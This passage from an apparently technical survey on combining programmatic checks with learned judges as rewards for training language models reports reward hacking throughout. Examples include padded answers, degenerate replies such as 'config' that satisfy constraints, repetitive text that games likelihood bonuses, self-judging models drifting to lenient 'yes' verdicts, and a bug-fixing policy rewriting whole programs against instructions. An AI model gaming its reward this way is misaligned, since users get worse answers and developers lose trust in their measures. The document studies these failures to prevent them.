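$$r = \begin{cases} s, & \text{if the answer passes} \\ 0, & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

A now gets a reward of 0.40, B gets 0.90, and C and D get 0. Training makes invented quotations less likely, however highly the judge scores answers that contain them. But B's advantage is +1.55, compared with +0.20 for A, so the policy learns to pad its answers. A gate removes answers that fail the check, but the judge's score alone determines the ranking of those that pass.

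As more answers pass the check, training can even make a good answer less likely. If C's quotation were genuine, C would earn 0.95 and the group's average would rise to 0.56. A would then fall below the average, so training would make it less likely, even though it had passed the check and had not changed.

Gates still work well for setting priorities. Liu and colleagues compared giving an important reward a larger weight with making an easier reward conditional on it. The conditional version led to better performance on the important goal, and smaller changes to the weights then had more of their intended effect.

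*ReCode* (2025) uses a judge to score the reasoning behind a computer program, with a gate that counts the score only if the program passes its tests. If the score were simply added to the test results, the policy could raise its reward with impressive reasoning even when the program failed. For instruction following, *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* describes a gate that adds a fixed bonus to answers that pass the check and get a high score from the judge.

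Some gates are softer and only limit the judge's score. *AgentTune* (2026), a training system for models that use tools, caps the score at 0.2 if an answer has no words in common with the passages the model retrieved. This keeps an answer unrelated to its sources from getting a high score. It would not catch C, which could discuss warfarin in the leaflet's vocabulary and still invent the quotation.

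### When every answer fails

A strict gate has a cost that grows with the difficulty of the check. If every answer in a group fails, every reward is zero and the group provides no training signal. For a policy that passes with probability $p$ and writes $G$ answers per prompt, the chance of this is

$$(1 - p)^G$$

If each answer has a probability $p = 0.05$ of passing, the chance that none of eight answers passes is 66%. Requiring an answer to pass several checks at once can easily make $p$ low. If a policy passes each of five independent checks 60% of the time, only 7.8% of its answers pass all five, and about half of its groups of eight contain no passing answer.

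*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) measured how often this happens in mathematics. Before training, every answer sampled from a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed on 45.6% of the prompts in one dataset and 82.9% in a harder one. After one pass through the training data, the shares were still 39.9% and 78.2%. A 7-billion-parameter model did only slightly better. Groups in which every answer fails waste computation and may also undo earlier learning, because the penalty for moving away from the starting model still applies.

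When only one answer passes the check, it gets the largest possible advantage whether the judge gave it 0.05 or 0.95, because the judge's score cancels out of the formula. On hard prompts, a gate can therefore strongly reinforce an answer that the judge correctly rated as poor.

To recover the wasted groups, Agrawal and colleagues use a judge only when every answer fails. If some answers pass and others fail, only the check counts. The judge scores each step of the reasoning, and a step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one.

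For the four warfarin answers, this rule wouldn't use the judge's score, because two answers pass and two fail. A and B would get the same advantage, so the rule wouldn't reward padding, but it wouldn't reward clarity either. Once the policy had learned to quote accurately, every answer would pass, and the method doesn't use the judge then either. The method suits mathematics, where the goal is to pass the check, but in an open-ended task the check doesn't cover most of the goal.

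### Ranking passing and failing answers separately

Stratified scoring uses the check to divide the answers into two groups and the judge to rank the answers within each. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, call their version HERO. With the settings from their main experiments, the reward is

$$r = c + \alpha(2u - 1)$$

As before, $c$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The value $u$ is the judge's score, rescaled separately for passing and failing answers so that the lowest score in each group becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The constant $\alpha$ limits the judge's influence. The researchers set it to 0.05 for problems with easily checked answers and 0.1 for the others.

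With $\alpha = 0.05$, B earns 1.05, A earns 0.95, C earns 0.05 and D earns −0.05. Their advantages are now +1.09, +0.90, −0.90 and −1.09, respectively. Training still reinforces the padded answer more than the short one, but it firmly reinforces both, and the difference is much smaller than with a gate.

One reason to rank the failing answers is that the check may have rejected some correct ones. On a set of problems whose answers are hard to compare automatically, one checking program accepted no wrong answers but recognised only 68.4% of the right ones. A reward model with a lenient threshold recognised 91.7% of the right answers but accepted 46.4% of the wrong ones. The reward model can therefore help find correct or nearly correct answers among those the program rejects.

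The researchers trained a policy with 4 billion parameters on 2,000 mathematics problems at a time. They compared HERO with the check alone and with the reward model alone, on four tests whose answers were easy to check and two where a language model had to compare the answers with the reference. Each cell gives the average percentage of correct answers on the four easily checked tests, then on the other two.

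| Training problems | Check alone | Reward model alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily checked | 58.3 / 57.1 | 56.4 / 54.6 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 47.4 / 54.2 | 55.1 / 53.7 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Half of each | 56.1 / 58.9 | 55.1 / 54.0 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO did best in every comparison, but its lead was much smaller when all the training problems were hard to check. Training on those problems with the check alone was of little use, and it left the policy slightly below its starting score of 48.2 on the easily checked tests.

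A weighted sum of the same two scores did poorly. With easily checked training problems and weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the check, the policy scored between 55.9 and 58.7 on the easily checked tests, about the same as with the check alone. On one of the two harder tests, it scored between 60.2 and 61.4, compared with 61.0 for the check alone and 73.2 for HERO. The reward model therefore added almost nothing to the sum but helped a great deal when it only ranked answers within each group. A much larger reward model, with 72 billion parameters, brought no clear further gain.

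Most of HERO's benefit came from ranking the answers that failed the check. Adding the judge's ranking only among those answers raised the score on the harder test from 62.2 to 68.4. This makes sense when a check rejects many correct answers. It is less reassuring for the warfarin question, where the check rightly rejects C but the judge still ranks C above D.

The limit on the judge's influence also disappears when every answer passes or every answer fails. The rewards then lie between 0.95 and 1.05, or between −0.05 and 0.05, and the standard advantage formula scales these small differences up to the usual size. If all four warfarin answers had passed, their advantages would be the same as with the judge alone, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

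Tao and colleagues trained a policy on this reward model's scores alone, using hard-to-check problems. Its average reward rose from below 5 to over 30 in 100 steps, but its accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero by step 150. With easily checked problems, accuracy stayed near 80%. HERO's final scores show no sign of such a collapse, perhaps because groups with both passing and failing answers kept correcting the policy. But all of HERO's tasks are mathematical, so an answer that passes the check is usually right. An essay that passes a check on its quotations may still be bad in every other way.

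### Setting limits instead of giving rewards

Constrained optimisation treats the check as a limit on how often the policy may fail, so that passing it earns no reward in itself. The policy tries to raise the judge's average score while keeping failures below the limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(F(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

$J(\pi)$ is the judge's average score for policy $\pi$, $F(\pi)$ is the share of the policy's answers that fail the check, and $d$ is the highest share allowed. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty for failure. Training raises $\lambda$ while $F(\pi)$ is above $d$ and lowers it once $F(\pi)$ falls below $d$, so nobody has to guess the right weight in advance.

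Xu, Helenowski and colleagues at Meta made an influential early attempt at this for language models in *The Perfect Blend* (2024). They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on chat, instruction following, mathematics and programming, user engagement, and harmful requests. Three reward models, for helpfulness, engagement and safety, scored the answers, which were also subject to constraints that varied with the task. Programs tested more than 30 kinds of explicit instruction, compared mathematical answers with the known results and ran code against unit tests. Language models looked for false claims, unsafe answers and needless refusals. *The Perfect Blend* calls both the programs and these language models "judges", but only the programs are checks in the strict sense.

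The paper states its aim as a constrained problem but avoids the multiplier, because adjusting a multiplier is difficult in large-scale training. Its main version uses a gate, which gives a reward of zero to any answer that breaks a constraint. Another version keeps only the passing answer with the highest score from the judge and trains the policy to imitate it. From the four warfarin answers, it would choose B. If no answer passes, it uses a prepared answer that meets the constraints or skips the prompt.

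A policy trained without constraints, using an older reinforcement learning method and one reward model for all tasks, went from solving 51% of a set of basic programming problems to solving 0.2%. The policy trained with the gate solved 63%. The unconstrained policy still solved 62% when the prompt included four worked examples, so it could still program but no longer answered a plain request in a form that passed the tests. When all the constraints were removed from the gated method, its programming scores also began to fall after about 180 steps.

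A third version trains on pairs of answers. It uses the passing answer that the judge scored highest as the good example and the failing answer that the judge scored lowest as the bad one. Here it would pair B with D, so the policy would never learn from C, the answer the judge overrates most. This version gained the least overall, and its score for instruction following fell from 0.75 to 0.70, although the experiments don't show whether the choice of pairs was the cause.

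*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) uses the framework from *The Perfect Blend* to train models that correct their own reasoning. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) return to adjustable multipliers in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, adding them to GRPO. They normalise the main reward and each constraint separately before combining them, because otherwise changing one multiplier also changes the influence of all the other terms.

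Suppose the warfarin policy may fail the quotation check in at most 1% of its answers, and the check starts with a weight of 0.3 and the judge with 0.7. C is ahead of A at first. But half the answers fail the check, so training raises its weight, and A overtakes C when that weight reaches about 0.49. At 0.7, the advantages are +0.45 for A, +0.97 for B and −0.38 for C. B stays ahead of A throughout because the limit does not restrict padding.

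Girgis and colleagues compared this method with a strict gate in a driving simulation. The gate reduced the reward to zero for a collision, leaving the road or driving in the wrong direction. The gated policy scored 0.612, worse than the starting model's 0.651, while the constrained policy scored 0.774. The researchers attribute the gated policy's decline to losing the training signal whenever an attempt breaks a rule, whereas their softer constraints still distinguish one violation from several.

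A second experiment tested the method on school mathematics, with short answers as the main reward and limits on incorrect or badly formatted ones. A model with 7 billion parameters answered 88.7% of problems correctly, compared with 76.8% for the method from *GDPO*, which normalises the rewards and adds them. Its answers were about twice as long as those from the *GDPO* method. The limit on incorrect answers kept the model from sacrificing correctness for brevity, which is easier to achieve. The experiments show that multipliers can enforce limits, but neither included a judge of writing quality, so they don't show that multipliers reduce the exploitation of a judge.

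A limit also permits some failures, and a policy may fail as often as the limit allows. In a simple grid game with a 1% limit on stepping into lava, the constrained policy's failure rate rose towards the limit. If a judge overrates some failing answers, as it does with C, those are the failures that get the most reward. A 1% failure rate may be harmless for a heading format, but hardly for invented medical quotations.

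### Trusting the judge when it agrees with the check

The influence of the judge can also depend on how well its scores match the check on the current prompt. Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, do this for programming, where unit tests provide the check:

$$\tilde{A}_i = A_i + \alpha\,\rho\,S_i$$

$A_i$ is the usual advantage calculated from the test results, and $S_i$ is the judge's score after the same group normalisation. $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the test results and the judge's scores within the group. It is high if the judge ranks passing answers above failing ones, zero if the two are unrelated, and negative if the judge tends to rank failing answers higher. The constant $\alpha$, here 0.5, sets the judge's maximum influence.

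In the warfarin example, the judge ranks the answers C, B, A, D. The passing answers come second and third and the failing ones first and last, so the correlation is zero. The method therefore gives the judge's score no weight, and A and B both get +1 while C and D both get −1. Because C fooled the judge, B gains nothing from padding.

A judge that was better at noticing invented quotations would change this result. If the judge gave C a score of 0.35, the correlation would be 0.89, A's advantage would fall to +0.84 and B's would rise to +1.77. Because the judge noticed an invented quotation, the method would also give more weight to its preference for padding. The correlation measures the judge's accuracy only on the property that the check covers.

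A negative correlation reverses the judge's ranking. If the judge gave A only 0.20 in the original example, the correlation would be −0.45 and A would move ahead of B. The reversal happens to help here, but it would also penalise a clear answer that the judge had rightly preferred. If every answer passes or every answer fails, the check results don't vary, so there is no correlation to calculate.

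Cao and He tested the method on six programming benchmarks with an 8-billion-parameter model. Their judge keeps learning from the test results while the policy trains. The policy solved 48.3% of problems on average, compared with 46.0% when $\rho$ was fixed at 1, so that the judge always had full influence, and 45.2% without the judge's term. The correlation rose from 0.18 at the start to 0.71, and the researchers saw no reward hacking.

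Those results show that the factor makes a learned judge more useful for passing tests, but not that it protects readability or other qualities that unit tests miss, because the benchmarks also score programs by running tests. The correlation is also noisy, since each group has only eight answers. A judge that assigned scores at random would typically have a correlation about 0.38 above or below zero. The method also needs a program to test for every training prompt, and Cao and He mention documentation as a task where such tests don't exist.

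### Why the padded answer keeps winning

The advantages of the four answers show how the rules differ. For the constraint, the table uses a weight of 0.7 on the check.

| Rule | A: short, passes | B: padded, passes | C: fluent, fails | D: confused, fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −0.82 | +0.90 | +1.08 | −1.16 |
| Weighted sum | −0.06 | +1.30 | +0.27 | −1.50 |
| Gate | +0.20 | +1.55 | −0.88 | −0.88 |
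| Stratified scoring | +0.90 | +1.09 | −0.90 | −1.09 |
| Constraint | +0.45 | +0.97 | −0.38 | −1.05 |
| Correlation weighting | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

No rule ranks A above B, because only the judge's score separates them and the judge scores padded answers higher. A developer who wants A to win needs a better judge or a check that B fails. Under a gate with a word limit that B exceeds, only A would receive a reward, and its advantage would be +1.73 despite its low score. An answer that replaced the signs of bleeding with reassurance would still pass the word limit if it stayed under 300 words.

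## Constraint checks in writing and instruction following

People often attach constraints to a request, such as a word limit, a required phrase or a table with three columns. A short program can check many of these constraints, so developers use these checks to measure how well a model follows instructions and to reward it in training. The program rarely makes a mistake, but it accepts any text that satisfies the constraint, including text that ignores the rest of the request.

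The best-known test of this kind is IFEval, which Google released in 2023. It has 541 prompts and 25 kinds of constraint, mostly on length, keywords and format. By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) argued that developers had fitted their models to those 25 kinds, and introduced a harder test called IFBench. Its 300 prompts combine real users' requests with 58 new kinds of constraint, such as writing two statements for every question. Leading models of the time scored below 50%.

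### Training on the checks alone

Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on ordinary requests with added constraints. The reward for each answer was the total points for the constraints it satisfied. The training constraints came from IFEval and from 29 other kinds that the researchers wrote, and none came from IFBench. In a later run, the reward also depended on a reward model's assessment.

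| Benchmark | Before training | Checks alone | Checks and reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

Trained with the checks alone, the policy improved even on kinds of constraint it had not been trained on. Its score on IFBench's constraints on individual words rose from 7.0 to 48.1. But it lost more than a third of its score on AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers to general requests. Its scores fell by only about one point on school mathematics and about two on a test of general knowledge, so the training mostly harmed how the policy answered ordinary requests.

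In one example, the prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. It also required at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, five uses of "interview" and four unrelated keywords, including "shoulder". The policy's answer kept repeating the required words in bold and never mentioned the flowers.

Some constraints conflict with the request, so following them can make an answer worse without any exploitation. A tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice will be worse than an ordinary recipe, whoever writes it. To measure the loss of quality, Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate how well each answer met the request, with the constraint removed from the prompt. GPT-4.1 rated answers from the untrained policy higher, but this comparison alone can't distinguish exploitation from the unavoidable loss of quality caused by an awkward constraint.

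### Adding a reward model's verdict

The researchers' remedy was to adjust the reward of answers that had earned something from the checks:

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1, & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5, & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V, & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

$V$ is the reward from the constraint checks and $S$ is the reward model's score. The threshold of 7 is roughly that model's average score, so the rule tests only whether an answer is better than usual. An answer that fails every check gets no credit for good writing.

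This reduced the policy's drop on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.2 points to 1.9, but its gains also shrank, from 19.1 points to 4.5 on IFBench and from 11.1 to 5 on IFEval. The comparison isn't exact because the second run sampled 8 answers per prompt instead of the standard 16.

The formula may partly explain the smaller gains. Suppose a prompt has two constraints worth one point each. An answer that satisfies one of them and gets a high score from the reward model earns 2, while an answer that satisfies both and gets a low score earns 1.5. The rule is therefore a gate only for answers that satisfy neither constraint. Otherwise, the policy can make up for a missed constraint with writing that the reward model scores highly.

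### Good constraint scores, poor answers

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* shows that the problem also occurs in frontier models. The researchers ran current models on IFBench and had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate how well each answer met the request, from 1 to 10. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to get lower ratings. All the models they compared answered well when the request had no constraint, so the low ratings did not reflect a lack of ability.

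DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a full explanation and earned an average rating of 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The rating fell to 2.00, but IFBench counted the answer as a complete success. Some model developers and the testing company Artificial Analysis report only the constraint score from IFBench, which would not show this drop in rating.

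The researchers found the same pattern in OLMo 3, a family of open models whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, the later version satisfied more constraints but answered the requests less well. The training also included other tasks, so these pairs can't show that the constraint checks caused the decline.

Stronger evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which researchers trained five model configurations, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on about 95,000 prompts with one to five constraints each. Training on the checks alone raised the average share of IFBench prompts satisfied from 26.98% to 44.93%, while average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

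They also grouped the prompts by whether the starting model and the trained model had met the constraint. Quality fell by 2.05 points where only the trained model passed, and the difficulty of the constraint might explain some of that drop. But quality also fell by 1.26 points where both models passed. The starting model had already met those constraints with better answers, so a conflict between the constraint and the request can't explain that loss.

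The policies had learned to write less. The smallest model's answers shrank from an average of 485 tokens to 152. When a user asked what a piece of code did and required that no word appear more than five times, the trained policy answered "config". The untrained model had satisfied the same constraint with a useful explanation. A very short answer is a safe way to satisfy many constraints, and the reward did not discourage it.

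### Measuring whether an answer fits the request

The researchers' remedy, CALIF, uses no judge. It starts from a way of splitting up the probability of an answer $y$, given a request $x$ and constraints $c$:

$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid y, x)\; p(y \mid x)$$

The first factor on the right is the probability that the answer satisfies the constraints, which the checks measure. The second is the probability of the answer given the request alone, which the check-only reward leaves out. "Config" satisfies the constraint on repeated words, but it is a very improbable reply to someone who wants some code explained.

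A language model can estimate the second factor because it assigns a probability to every token. CALIF uses a frozen copy of the starting policy, given only the request, to compute the answer's average log-likelihood per token, $\ell$. For a request to explain relativistic speed with an emoji after every sentence, $\ell$ was −1.25 for the untrained model's answer, a typical probability of 29% per token. For the check-only policy's answer, it was −5.05, or 0.6% per token.

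Before training, the starting policy writes two reference answers for each prompt, one with the constraints and one without. The frozen copy then scores both as replies to the request alone. The score of the constrained answer, $\ell_0$, shows how well the model addressed the request under the constraints before training. The score of the unconstrained answer, $\ell_1$, shows how predictable its natural reply is. These two values divide possible answers into three regions:

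$$r = \begin{cases} V, & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ V + 0.1, & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } V > 0 \\ 0, & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

Here $V$ is the share of constraints satisfied. An answer below the lower limit keeps its reward from the checks but gets no bonus, because it may address the request less well than the starting policy did. An answer between the limits gets the bonus if it satisfies at least one constraint. An answer above the upper limit gets no reward, however many constraints it satisfies. If the two reference values are in the wrong order, there is no bonus, and only the upper limit applies.

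The upper limit is there because policies exploit likelihood too. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a policy can make its answer more likely by repeating itself. The researchers tested this on the smallest model with a bonus, capped at 0.1, that kept growing as the answer became more likely. They also tried removing each limit in turn.

| Reward | Constraints satisfied (%) | Quality | Average length in tokens |
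|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checks alone | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Growing likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

The growing bonus produced long, repetitive answers that were even worse than those from the checks alone. Only 18% of the two-token sequences in these long answers were distinct, compared with 71% before training. Without the lower limit, the policy went back to very short answers, because almost anything that passed a check could earn the bonus.

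Group normalisation magnifies the 0.1 bonus whenever all the answers in a group satisfy the same constraints. This probably explains why the bonus could change the policy's behaviour, even though the checks give a reward of up to 1.

Across the five configurations, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 34.64%, less than half the gain from check-only training. Average quality ended at 4.59, slightly above where it began. When both the starting and trained policies passed the checks, quality did not change. With GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, CALIF's answers beat those of the check-only policies 78.1% of the time, counting ties as half a win. On three other benchmarks, which use rubrics to test a wider range of instructions, CALIF beat the starting policy in 40 of 45 comparisons, while check-only training did so in 14.

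A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting policy could not replace it. When the researchers raised that penalty until quality returned to its original level, constraint satisfaction was 23.00%, barely above the 22.22% before training. This matches Gao and colleagues' finding that such a penalty mostly acts like stopping training earlier.

### Likelihood or a judge

The researchers also compared CALIF with two judges, the starting policy and a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Following Pyatkin and colleagues, they gave the 0.1 bonus to answers that satisfied a constraint and scored above the judge's average. Each cell gives constraint satisfaction on IFBench, then quality.

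| Source of the bonus | Tülu 3 8B | Qwen3-4B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| CALIF | 29.78 / 5.23 | 43.33 / 4.95 |
| The starting policy as judge | 28.11 / 4.64 | 39.33 / 5.23 |
| The larger model as judge | 26.89 / 5.43 | 41.00 / 5.32 |

CALIF satisfied more constraints, but the judges usually led to higher quality ratings. Those ratings favour the judges somewhat, because the evaluation used the same grading instructions as the reward. With the rubric benchmarks included, CALIF did best on 10 of 11 measures for Tülu and 7 of 11 for Qwen. CALIF also takes less computation, since the frozen starting policy is usually already in memory.

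Quality collapsed with the checks alone but not with either kind of bonus, so including some second signal that depends on the request seems to matter more than which one is used. Likelihood, like a judge's score, is a learned signal with gaps. A fluent, conventional answer can easily fall between CALIF's two limits even if it is false. Language models also supplied all the quality ratings in this study.

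### Programs for some constraints, a judge for the others

Programs cannot check many constraints, such as a request for a formal style or for advice aimed at beginners. *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses programs to test length, format and keywords, and a judge that reasons before giving a verdict to decide whether the answer meets all the other constraints. Each part of the check scores 0 or 1, and the reward is the average.

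Before training, they tested this division by having programs and the judge identify which of two answers followed the instructions. When the answers differed in length, format or keywords, programs succeeded on 60.6% of pairs and the judge on 31.5%. When they differed in style or content, programs succeeded on 13.2% and the judge on 48.1%. Ties probably counted as failures, since guessing would succeed on about half the pairs. The judge was especially poor at counting words and keywords, which is easy for a program.

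The researchers then trained an earlier version of Tülu 3 8B on 22,000 instructions with about six constraints each.

| Reward | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4 | 63.0 |
| Programs only | 74.7 | 59.0 |
| Judge for every constraint | 81.7 | 70.0 |
| Programs and judge | 84.5 | 72.0 |

CFBench covers many kinds of constraint, including ones that no program can test. Training with programs alone lowered the CFBench score but raised the IFEval score. Using the judge for everything came within three points of the combined method on both benchmarks. The judge-based reward rose faster during training, and Peng and colleagues suspect that it was easier to exploit.

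With the combined reward, this policy's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, and a second model's score slipped from 16.6 to 15.5. Neither model had the kind of fall that Pyatkin and colleagues saw. The first model had more room to improve because it started from a low score. The choice of constraints probably helped as well. Peng and colleagues had a language model read good existing answers and describe constraints that those answers already met, so every prompt had at least one answer that satisfied both the request and the constraints. An answer like "config" would have failed most of the constraints on content.

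The judge accounted for about 80% of the time per training step. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained to imitate it cut the time needed to compute rewards by a third, and the resulting policy scored 80.0 on IFEval.

To measure how much the programs add when a judge already scores quality, Weng and colleagues trained the policy with the lowest starting scores with and without the programs. Adding them to a rubric and an overall score raised IFEval from 65.7 to 69.2 and the average score on a writing benchmark from 58.4 to 59.3. When they used the combined score to rank existing answers, the programs raised accuracy on precise instructions from 68.3% to 71.0% and left accuracy on mathematics and safety unchanged. The programs mainly improved performance on the constraints they checked, with no visible harm to the writing.

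### How much accuracy a judge gives up

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge with exact checks on the same prompts. The Cohere researchers used 56,339 prompts whose constraints a program could test, but in most experiments they did not use the program to compute the reward. Instead, a language model turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and a judge scored each response against the checklist, with every question weighted equally. The policy's score on IFEval rose from 73.89 to 85.00 with the best judge, compared with 88.92 when the program supplied the reward.

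After 200 training steps, the policy scored 84.00 with generated checklists, 86.58 when the same judge had the true list of constraints, and 87.20 with the program. Most of the difference therefore came from missing or badly worded checklist questions rather than from the judge's wrong answers, even though the judge accepted about 29% of the constraints that the starting policy's responses had not met. IFEval doesn't test how well a response meets the request, so these results can't show whether the quality of the writing suffered.

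The judge failed completely when it was also the model in training. Using one model for both jobs saves memory and computation, but the policy can then earn more reward either by writing better answers or by becoming a more lenient judge. Ordinary training does not favour better answers over leniency, and the model drifted towards answering "yes" to everything. Over 400 steps, its reward rose while its IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1.

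Dash and colleagues made this arrangement stable by also training the model as a judge. They trained it on examples with known correct verdicts and on recent answers where its repeated verdicts had mostly agreed. They also penalised "yes" verdicts on answers that had failed some part of the checklist. With eight verdicts per question, the policy reached 77.02 after 100 steps, a gain of only three points, and the method still needed labelled examples from outside the model. Using a frozen copy of the starting policy as a separate judge prevented the collapse but did not improve the score, which was 73.83 after 200 steps.

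### Making checks from a reference text

The checks described so far come from constraints in the prompt, but most writing requests contain few constraints or none. Jiang and colleagues instead derive keyword lists and style tests from reference answers. A language model lists the points that a response must cover, then picks out short keywords for each one. Training does not involve a judge.

The content score for each point depends on the order of the keywords:

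$$\frac{\operatorname{len}\bigl(\operatorname{LCS}(K_z, K_y)\bigr)}{\max\bigl(\operatorname{len}(K_z), \operatorname{len}(K_y)\bigr)}$$

$K_z$ is the sequence of keywords as they occur in the reference, and $K_y$ is the sequence in the policy's answer. LCS is the longest common subsequence, the longest series of keywords that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference has four keywords and the answer has the same four in the same order, the score is 1. If the answer gives that sequence twice, the longest common subsequence still has four keywords but the answer's sequence has eight, so the score drops to 0.5.

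This protection was essential. When Jiang and colleagues simply rewarded the share of keywords present, the policy wrote very long answers to include as many as possible. Its average over five benchmarks was 17.8, which was no better than the 18.1 achieved with no content score and well below the full method's 31.1.

A model with 3 billion parameters did better with the full method than when it was trained on scores from a reward model, where it averaged 28.8, or from a rubric judge, where it averaged 28.3. A larger model that had already learned to follow instructions reached 46.4 with the full method, compared with 44.5 when trained on the reward model's scores. The policy trained on the reward model's scores kept favouring longer answers. With the reference-based checks, answers grew longer at first and then became shorter again.

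These averages rely heavily on benchmarks where language models judge the answers. A sequence of keywords also can't capture everything a sentence means. A reference for the warfarin question might contain "ibuprofen", "warfarin" and "bleeding". An answer claiming that ibuprofen taken with warfarin does not cause bleeding has the same words in the same order, so it would get full marks for that point. Training may not reward this often, since what the policy has already learned makes the correct statement more likely, but the formula doesn't prevent it.

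### Creative writing and its readers

Constraints are common in commercial and creative writing too. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang et al., 2025) gives the example of an advertising slogan that must start with "X" and have no more than 15 words. The paper's reward model gave 8.9 to a slogan that met both conditions and 9.0 to one that did not, so training on its scores alone would have favoured the wrong slogan.

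The Tencent researchers trained this reward model on 200,000 samples in which people had chosen the better of two texts. A second model, Qwen2.5-72B, makes a checklist for each prompt and decides whether the text satisfies every item. This model assesses even word limits, so both signals come from judges rather than checks.

Their way of combining the two avoids a fixed weight. In each group of $n$ texts, $k$ of which break a constraint, they subtract the same penalty $\delta$ from all the violators:

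$$\delta \ge \frac{n\,(r_{\max} + \gamma) - \sum_i r_i}{n - k}$$

Here $r_i$ is the quality score of text $i$, $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the violators, and $\gamma$ is a chosen margin. The penalty is just large enough to put the highest-scoring violator below the group's new average by that margin. In the researchers' example, the scores of three texts total 19, and the only violator scores 8. With a margin of 1, the penalty is 4, which lowers the violator's score to 4 and the group's average to 5. The method skips groups in which every text breaks a constraint.

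The results for a 32-billion-parameter model show what each signal contributed. On WriteEval, the researchers' own benchmark, Claude Opus 4 compares each text with the one human experts picked as the best of six models' attempts.

| Reward | WriteEval wins (%) | ComplexBench (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.93 | 74.78 | 83.36 |
| Quality only | 7.95 | 68.42 | 80.41 |
| Constraints only | 1.24 | 83.94 | 82.77 |
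| Simple average of both | 6.40 | 73.91 | 84.04 |
| Variable penalty | 11.56 | 79.04 | 86.65 |

Training on quality alone made the model worse at following constraints, and training on constraints alone made its writing worse. The constraints-only policy improved by nine points on ComplexBench, which is scored using questions about each part of a complicated instruction, but fell slightly on IFEval, which is scored by programs. The policy may have learned what the constraint judge tends to accept, although the two benchmarks also contain different constraints, which could explain the difference.

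Liao and colleagues then asked human experts to compare texts from the different policies. The experts preferred the variable-penalty method to both baselines they saw, with a reported overall win rate of 72.75%. This is the best evidence so far that people like the results of combining constraints with a quality score. It supports the combination as a whole, but doesn't show how a program would have performed in place of the constraint judge. Weng and colleagues also ran a blinded comparison with three non-expert readers, but consider it too small for firm conclusions.

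A quality judge can also reward stories that are all alike. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on prompts from a Reddit forum, rewarding it when a judge preferred its story to a human-written one. The model won more of these comparisons, but its stories became less varied and less like human ones in features such as tone and pacing.

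The MIT researchers restrained it with a second model, trained alongside the policy to distinguish human-written stories from generated ones. A story earns a reward only if it wins the comparison, and the reward is the second model's estimated probability that a person wrote it. If the policy overuses a plot or a tone, the second model learns to recognise it and the reward falls. The second model is given only a short description of each story, so it can't rely on superficial differences in wording.

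With this reward, the share of wins against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, and the stories were more varied than with the judge alone. GPT-5.5, a different and stronger judge, decided the wins and still chose the human story in most comparisons. Damani and colleagues did not ask readers which stories they liked.

They also tried the method on bug fixing, with unit tests as the check. A policy rewarded only for passing the tests rewrote whole programs, despite instructions not to. Adding the model that recognised human corrections kept the changes small, and the policy fixed 65% of the bugs, up from 50% before training. The tests did not measure the size of a change, but the policy learned to prefer small changes from the human examples, without a hand-written rule.

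## Looking up the facts in long answers

An answer can satisfy every constraint on its form and still be false. To reward accuracy in a long answer, developers split it into single claims, look for evidence on each one and combine the results into a score. Researchers first used this procedure to evaluate finished models, with tools such as FActScore, which compares the claims in a biography with Wikipedia. Developers later began using it as a training reward, and policies have raised their scores in several ways without becoming more informative or even more accurate.

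### From claims to a reward

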